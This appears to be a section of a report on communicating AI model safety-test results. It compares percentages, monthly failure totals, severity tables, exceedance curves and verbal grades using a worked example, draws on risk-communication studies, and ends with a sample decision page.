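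The failure count lets a reader see how small the test was. That may help, because the online workers in Vivalt and Coville's study responded more to sample sizes than to confidence intervals. The reader still needs the figure of 5 million conversations to work out a monthly total. A hasty reader may take the 2 as the number of failures to expect, or the 0.15% as a forecast. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which people who read "more than X" tended to infer extreme values. Readers may not treat "as high as 0.15%" the same way, but evaluators can easily add that it is a limit, not an estimate.

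A reader who knows the traffic can multiply the rate by 50 to get 5,000 failures a month. The rates 12, 100 and 360 are also easy to compare because they share a denominator. Written as "1 in N", the same range would run from 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 280, where the larger number means the smaller risk. Trevena and colleagues report strong evidence that people find "1 in N" harder to understand and that it makes risks seem larger, and they advise against ever using it. Waters, Foust and colleagues (2021) give the same advice in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices*. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave far lower answers in this form, but they were producing a probability instead of reading one.

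The choice between a percentage and a frequency such as "100 per 100,000" is less clear. Trevena and colleagues accept either for a single risk, as long as readers are told the group and period it applies to. They see no benefit in printing both, and a possible advantage for percentages when readers compare two risks. There is some evidence that a risk looks larger as a frequency, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers. Waters and colleagues call this "imagining the numerator", meaning that a reader pictures the 100 failures and forgets the 99,900 conversations that went well.

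Small denominators are easier to understand and remember than 100,000. But "0.1 failures per 100 conversations" is hardly an improvement, and a denominator of 1,000 would be too small for severe failures. A percentage is probably better for rates this low.

### A monthly total

The fourth version does the multiplication for the reader:

> "Expect about 5,000 failures a month in 5 million conversations (95% range: 600 to 18,000)."

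A support manager can plan staffing from this sentence without doing any arithmetic, and anyone who wants the rate can divide to get it. The sentence doesn't show how bad the failures will be. The range is wide only because the test was small, but readers could mistake it for a forecast that some months will have 600 failures and others 18,000.

Readers may also distrust a total that seems too large for such a small rate. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, tested ways of explaining a risk that accumulates. On the day before Thanksgiving 2020, they told Americans that if 4% of a community had COVID-19, a dinner for ten had a 40% chance of including an infected person. (That is ten times 4%. If the guests' infections are independent, the correct figure is about 34%.) One group saw only a bar chart of the final figure, while another saw a series of pictures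 that built up to it.

The researchers analysed the answers of 532 people who planned to eat with others. Those who saw only the bar chart raised their estimates of the risk, yet their concern fell by about five points on a 100-point scale. Concern didn't fall significantly in the step-by-step group. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2022 with an imaginary disease and an icon chart, the single chart didn't reduce concern. Compared with the single chart, the step-by-step version raised people's ratings of their own understanding by about 12 points out of 100 and their trust by about 9.

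None of the formats detectably changed people's actual holiday plans. People who rate their own understanding highly can also be wrong, as anyone who accepted the 40% was. So the experiments modestly support printing the multiplication, "0.1% × 5 million = 5,000", beside the total, but they give no reason to expect that it will change a decision.

### A table by severity, and the stories beside it

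Splitting the monthly total by severity gives the fifth version:

| Repair time | Seen in 2,000 prompts | Expected per month | 95% range per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 1 | 2,500 | 60 to 14,000 |
| 2 to 20 hours | 1 | 2,500 | 60 to 14,000 |
| 20 hours or more (severe) | 0 | no estimate | up to 7,500 |

A reader can now see that the test found no severe failures but can't rule out thousands of them. But the ranges are much wider than before. The top of the range is about 220 times the bottom in each of the first two rows, compared with 30 times for all failures together, because each of those rows is based on a single failure. Dividing the failures among more rows would widen the ranges further.

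Adding up the right-hand column gives a worst case of 35,500 failures, about twice the upper limit of 18,000 that the same test gives for all failures, because the rows can't all be at their upper limits at once. The last row also groups a 20-hour repair with one that would take a year. Whoever sets the boundaries can move a failure from "moderate" to "severe" by changing one number.

Evaluators usually also describe what happened in the worst cases, and readers may then pay more attention to the story than to the number. Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) studied this in *The Use of narrative evidence and explicit likelihood by decisionmakers*, using forecasts like those intelligence agencies write. People could use a stated probability when it came without a story. When the forecast included a story, they used percentages better than frequencies or words.

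*Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007) reports a closely related experiment in more detail. In it, 305 people from Oregon each read one invented report about a possible terrorist attack in Washington and rated the risk from 0 to 10. Each report gave the chance of an attack as either 5% or 20%, in one of four formats, and half the reports also described the evidence. The table gives the average ratings.

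| Format | No story, 5% | No story, 20% | With story, 5% | With story, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ("highly unlikely", "fairly unlikely") | 4.55 | 5.40 | 5.67 | 5.05 |
| Frequency ("5 out of 100") | 4.05 | 5.17 | 5.24 | 5.32 |
| Percentage | 3.85 | 4.75 | 4.20 | 5.40 |
| Percentage with a range | 3.82 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.38 |

Without the story, people rated the 20% attack about one point riskier than the 5% attack in every format. With the story, the full gap remained only for percentages. It almost disappeared for frequencies, and with words people rated the less likely attack as riskier.

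Each average came from only about 20 people, and Dieckmann cautions that a larger experiment needs to confirm the pattern. The experiment's probabilities were also far higher than the failure rates in a safety report. Still, the pattern is the best reason here to prefer a percentage on a page that also describes incidents.

Education doesn't seem to remove the problem. Slides from Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, describe a test in which 58 people, nearly all graduate students, read three forecasts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%. The less numerate participants partly ignored the probabilities and responded more to the story.

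Stories may make a risk feel greater without changing readers' estimates of its probability. In the experiments in *The narrative bias revisited*, personal accounts had their largest effect on people's general sense of risk, which was measured without numbers and best predicted what they intended to do. Their probability estimates mainly followed the statistics. The accounts tended to raise the general sense of risk but not to lower it. Changing the number of accounts made no difference as long as the same share of them reported the harm, and that share is 100% on a page that describes two failures and no ordinary conversations.

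### Drawing an exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows how many failures to expect at or above each level of harm, so it doesn't need the category boundaries of a severity table. Evaluators can draw the curve in five steps.

1. Choose a scale of harm, such as hours of repair, and score every failure in the test on it.
2. For each severity s, count k(s), the number of failures at least that severe.
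3. Multiply by the exposure:

   expected failures per month at severity s or above = exposure × k(s) / n

   where n is the number of prompts.
4. Calculate the 95% range for k(s) failures in n prompts and multiply both ends by the exposure.
5. Plot severity along the bottom and monthly failures up the side. Logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies by ten, make room for both common and rare failures.

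Where k(s) is zero, the formula in step 3 gives an expected number of zero, which the test doesn't justify. A logarithmic scale has no zero anyway. The solid line should therefore stop at the worst failure in the test, and only the upper bound should continue, as a dashed line. The running example gives these points:

| Repair time of at least | Failures in the test | Solid line, per month | Top of the range, per month |
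|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 2,500 | 14,000 |
| 20 hours | 0 | none | 7,500 |
| 100 hours | 0 | none | 7,500 |
| 1,000 hours | 0 | none | 7,500 |

The dashed line is flat beyond five hours because the 2,000 prompts produced no 20-hour repairs and no catastrophes, which puts the same upper limit on how often each happens. One would still expect catastrophes to be rarer.

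The evaluators could instead extend the solid line, but they would have to assume how quickly failures become rarer as severity increases. The expected number of failures halves between one hour of repair time and five. If it kept halving with every fivefold increase in severity, there would be about 690 failures a month that took at least 100 hours to repair. If a failure ten times as severe were a tenth as common, there would be 125, and if it were a hundredth as common, there would be about 6. Two failures are too few to tell which of these is closest, so an extended line belongs on the graph only if the evaluators label it as an assumption and draw it differently.

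Evaluators could bring the dashed line down with better evidence, either by testing many more prompts or, where they have access to the model, by using the methods for sampling rare failures. Engineers can also design the system to cap the possible loss, which ends the curve at that amount. For example, if an agent can't issue a refund above $100, no single refund can cost more than that, whatever the failure rate.

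On ordinary scales, the area under the solid line is the total expected harm, which here is 5,000 × 1 hour plus 2,500 × 4 hours, or 15,000 hours of repair a month. The area doesn't have this meaning on logarithmic scales, and on either scale the total leaves out failures that the test didn't contain. If one conversation in a million caused 10,000 hours of work, those five failures a month would add 50,000 hours.

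A specialist can learn more from this curve than from any of the other formats, including how many failures exceed whatever limit the company sets. Other readers may overlook the words "at least" and add the points together, which would count the five-hour failures twice. They may also mistake the dashed line for a forecast of 7,500 catastrophes a month.

Barrett and colleagues recommended a curve like this for safety cases but didn't test one on readers. The response of the climate negotiators in Paris is a reason for caution, because seeing every model's projection didn't make them more likely to accept the highest temperatures. Trevena and colleagues also advise designers to consider how well their audience reads graphs.

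### Words and grades

The shortest version of all has no numbers:

> "Failures are rare. Safety grade: Excellent."

Without the definitions, a reader can't infer anything about how often the model fails from the grade "Excellent". AILuminate's threshold for that grade on hazardous prompts is a failure rate of 0.1%, so the model just qualified with two failures in 2,000, and a third would have lowered its grade. A buyer who sees only the grade can't know how close the model came to missing it.

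Official scales that define words for probability are too coarse to distinguish the failure rates that matter for a large deployment. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several of these scales. The top category covers 99% to 100% on the scales of the European Food Safety Authority and the UN's climate panel, and starts at 90% on NATO's. If success had to be at least 99% likely to earn the top word, a model with 50,000 failures a month and one with 50 could both earn it.

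People also disagree about what words like "likely" mean, even when they use them professionally. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave "likely" values ranging from 8 to 64 out of 100.

A glossary does little to fix this. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements from American intelligence reports, such as a prediction that something was "very likely", and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. If the official range is 5–20% and someone answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

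The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Linking to a table of definitions, or showing the definition in a box when the reader pointed at the word, did not substantially improve the overlap. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues cite, people opened such a table only one time in eight. If a developer defines "very rare" only once in a report, many readers will probably use their own definition. The European guidance suggests putting the number before the word, because people in some studies agreed more closely on the meaning when the number came first.

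Writers sometimes prefer words to numbers because words let them exaggerate without stating anything plainly false. For example, a writer who knows the chance of something is 57% can call it "probable" without lying, but can't say it is 66%. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, paid people to tell someone else the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. They chose words over numbers 14% of the time when they earned more if the other person guessed accurately, 35% when they earned more if the guess was high, and 40% when they earned more if it was low.

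Thaler and colleagues found the same pattern among experts when they asked 145 social scientists to describe the results of real policy studies to government officials. The share who preferred words to numbers rose from 13% when the aim was to inform to 41% when it was to persuade. The 66 officials estimated effects 22% larger when the researcher had a reason to persuade them. The experiment can't show how often researchers do this in their own work, and most of the social scientists reported the numbers honestly even when they would have gained by exaggerating.

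In the experiment with the red balls, half the readers knew what their partner stood to gain, but they barely corrected for it. When the partner had a motive to mislead, readers' guesses were off by an average of 13 percentage points if the partner sent a number and 26 points if the partner sent words.

Ranges can serve the same purpose. Another group could choose between an exact number and a range ten points wide, which they could place wherever they liked. A motive to persuade raised the use of ranges from 22% to more than 50%. But an evaluator who commits in advance to a standard 95% interval has much less freedom to choose a range that suits their case.

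### What readers prefer and what they do with it

Two recent studies tested new formats for reports about AI risks. Both came from Nokia Bell Labs teams that shared several members, and in both, most readers preferred the new format.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that drafts the risk section of a model card, the document that describes a published AI model. The tool collects risks from similar models and past incidents, ranks them and suggests precautions. In the main study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two AI models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts. They could change their choice after reading about a past incident and the models' risk reports. In each group, between 58% and 70% preferred the new reports to the original risk sections.

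The new reports also led developers and designers to give better explanations for their choice, but the improvement among media professionals wasn't statistically significant. Three of the paper's authors scored the explanations, partly by counting the risks and precautions people mentioned, and a report that lists more of both gives readers more to mention. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the reports. The drop was larger with the new format, but not significantly.

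The study doesn't show whether anyone made a better decision, because Rao and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, so neither choice was right. With the new reports, 82% of developers changed their minds, compared with 76% with the old ones, but this could be good or bad.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a full report with a short card that set out a system's benefits beside its risks. In the study, 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public wrote emails for or against two imaginary supermarket systems, one of which recognised customers' faces at the checkout. They used the report for one email and the card for the other. Two of the paper's authors rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

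| Group | Preferred the card | Email quality with the report | Email quality with the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 58% | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts | 58% | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Members of the public | 70% | 1.91 | 2.92 |

Every group also finished faster with the card. Compliance experts took about seven and a half minutes instead of ten. Yet 42% of them preferred the report, and some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. A company that chose its format by reader preference would have found readers fairly evenly split and missed a large difference in quality.

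A high rating meant that the writer had used the document's information in a specific, well-argued email. Neither study had writers estimate how often the system would fail, so a writer could badly misjudge this and still get a high rating. The two studies support short, structured pages over long reports, but they don't show whether an evaluator should write "99.9%" or "5,000 a month".

### Do large counts alarm readers?

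"5,000 failures a month" sounds alarming and leaves out the 4,995,000 conversations without a failure. An official who sees only the count might block a useful model. Studies showing that risks look larger when stated as frequencies give this worry some support. However, those studies compared two forms of the same risk, whereas a monthly total also reflects how many conversations took place, which a percentage does not.

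One remedy is to state both the chance of a bad outcome and the chance of avoiding it. Waters and colleagues recommend telling people that they have a 5% risk of cancer and a 95% chance of not getting it. The benefits of a model still need their own measure, such as the number of customers whose problem it solved, because a model that refused every request could have 5 million conversations a month without a failure and help nobody.

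A better remedy is to also report the same count for whatever the company would otherwise use. Suppose its current model failed on four of the same 2,000 prompts. At 5 million conversations a month, that would mean about 10,000 failures, so 5,000 would look like an improvement.

The comparison is only weak evidence that the new model fails less often. The range for the current model is about 2,700 to 26,000 failures a month, which overlaps heavily with the new model's 600 to 18,000. If the two models were equally good and never failed on the same prompt, there would be a 69% chance of six failures splitting at least as unevenly as four to two. With ten times as many prompts and the same failure rates, the split would be 40 to 20, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The results don't show which model has fewer severe failures, because neither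 had any in 2,000 prompts and both have an upper bound of 7,500 a month.

Failure counts can also mislead when the model is compared with human staff. Suppose staff fail in 0.5% of conversations but can handle only 500,000 a month. They then have 2,500 failures a month, half as many as the model, even though they fail five times as often. An official who sees only the two counts will prefer the staff. If the staff handled as many conversations as the model, they would have 25,000 failures, but the company could never employ enough people to do that. A fair report gives the number of conversations beside every failure count and explains what would happen to the 4.5 million conversations the staff couldn't handle. If those customers would otherwise get no answer, the model's extra failures have to be weighed against the help it gives them.

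The failure rate for staff may also be too low, because companies often learn about employees' mistakes from complaints, and many customers never complain. The two figures measure different things unless someone grades a sample of staff conversations by the same rules.

The wording of a comparison can also sway the reader. Trevena and colleagues report that relative figures, such as "30% lower risk", tend to exaggerate a difference. For example, "half as many failures" describes both a fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. They also cite evidence that people perceive less risk when they read a baseline first and then the increase. An executive who learns that the new model beats the old one may stop asking whether 5,000 failures is acceptable.

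The exposure always belongs beside the failure count. A comparison is worth adding if both systems were tested with the same prompts and grader, provided the report includes both ranges and a note when the test can't distinguish the systems.

### A sample page

The page below gives percentages beside the descriptions of failures and adds monthly totals because they account for exposure. It has no grade and no exceedance curve, which would have only two steps here. A company whose tests produced dozens of failures could add the curve. The figures for the current model, the benefits, the reviewers' estimate and the limits are invented. Nobody has tested this page on executives or officials, and a company should do so before relying on it.

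| Item | What the page would state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model with the same instructions and filters that customers will get | Evidence: record of the test settings |
| Exposure | 5 million conversations a month | Judgment: forecast from past traffic |
| Test result | 2 failures in 2,000 prompts, neither of them severe | Evidence, apart from any grader errors |
| All failures | 0.1% of conversations (95% range: 0.012% to 0.36%). 0.1% × 5 million = about 5,000 a month (600 to 18,000) | Evidence, if the prompts resemble real conversations |
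| What went wrong | One failure took an hour to repair and the other took five hours | Evidence for the events, judgment for the repair times |
| Severe failures (20 hours of repair or more) | None in the test, which can't rule out a rate of 0.15%, or 7,500 a month. This is a limit, not a forecast | Evidence, on the same condition |
| Reviewers' estimate for severe failures | About one every two months, so at least one in the first year is almost certain | Judgment: based on earlier models and tests of the filters, with the reviewers' names and reasons attached |
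| Current model | 4 failures in the same 2,000 prompts, or about 10,000 a month (2,700 to 26,000). The test doesn't reliably show which model is safer | Evidence, on the same condition |
| Benefits | Solves 3.5 million customers' problems a month without staff, against 3 million for the current model | Evidence from a pilot, scaled up to full traffic |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, and users who try to make the model misbehave | Evidence for the gaps, judgment about how much they matter |
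| Limits set before the test | Withdraw the model after two severe failures in a month, or 10,000 failures of any kind | Judgment: signed and dated by the executive responsible |
| Recommendation | Release to a tenth of customers for one month. If those 500,000 conversations include no severe failure, the upper bound at full traffic falls from 7,500 a month to about 30 | Judgment. The lower bound would be evidence, if staff detect every severe failure and the first customers are typical |
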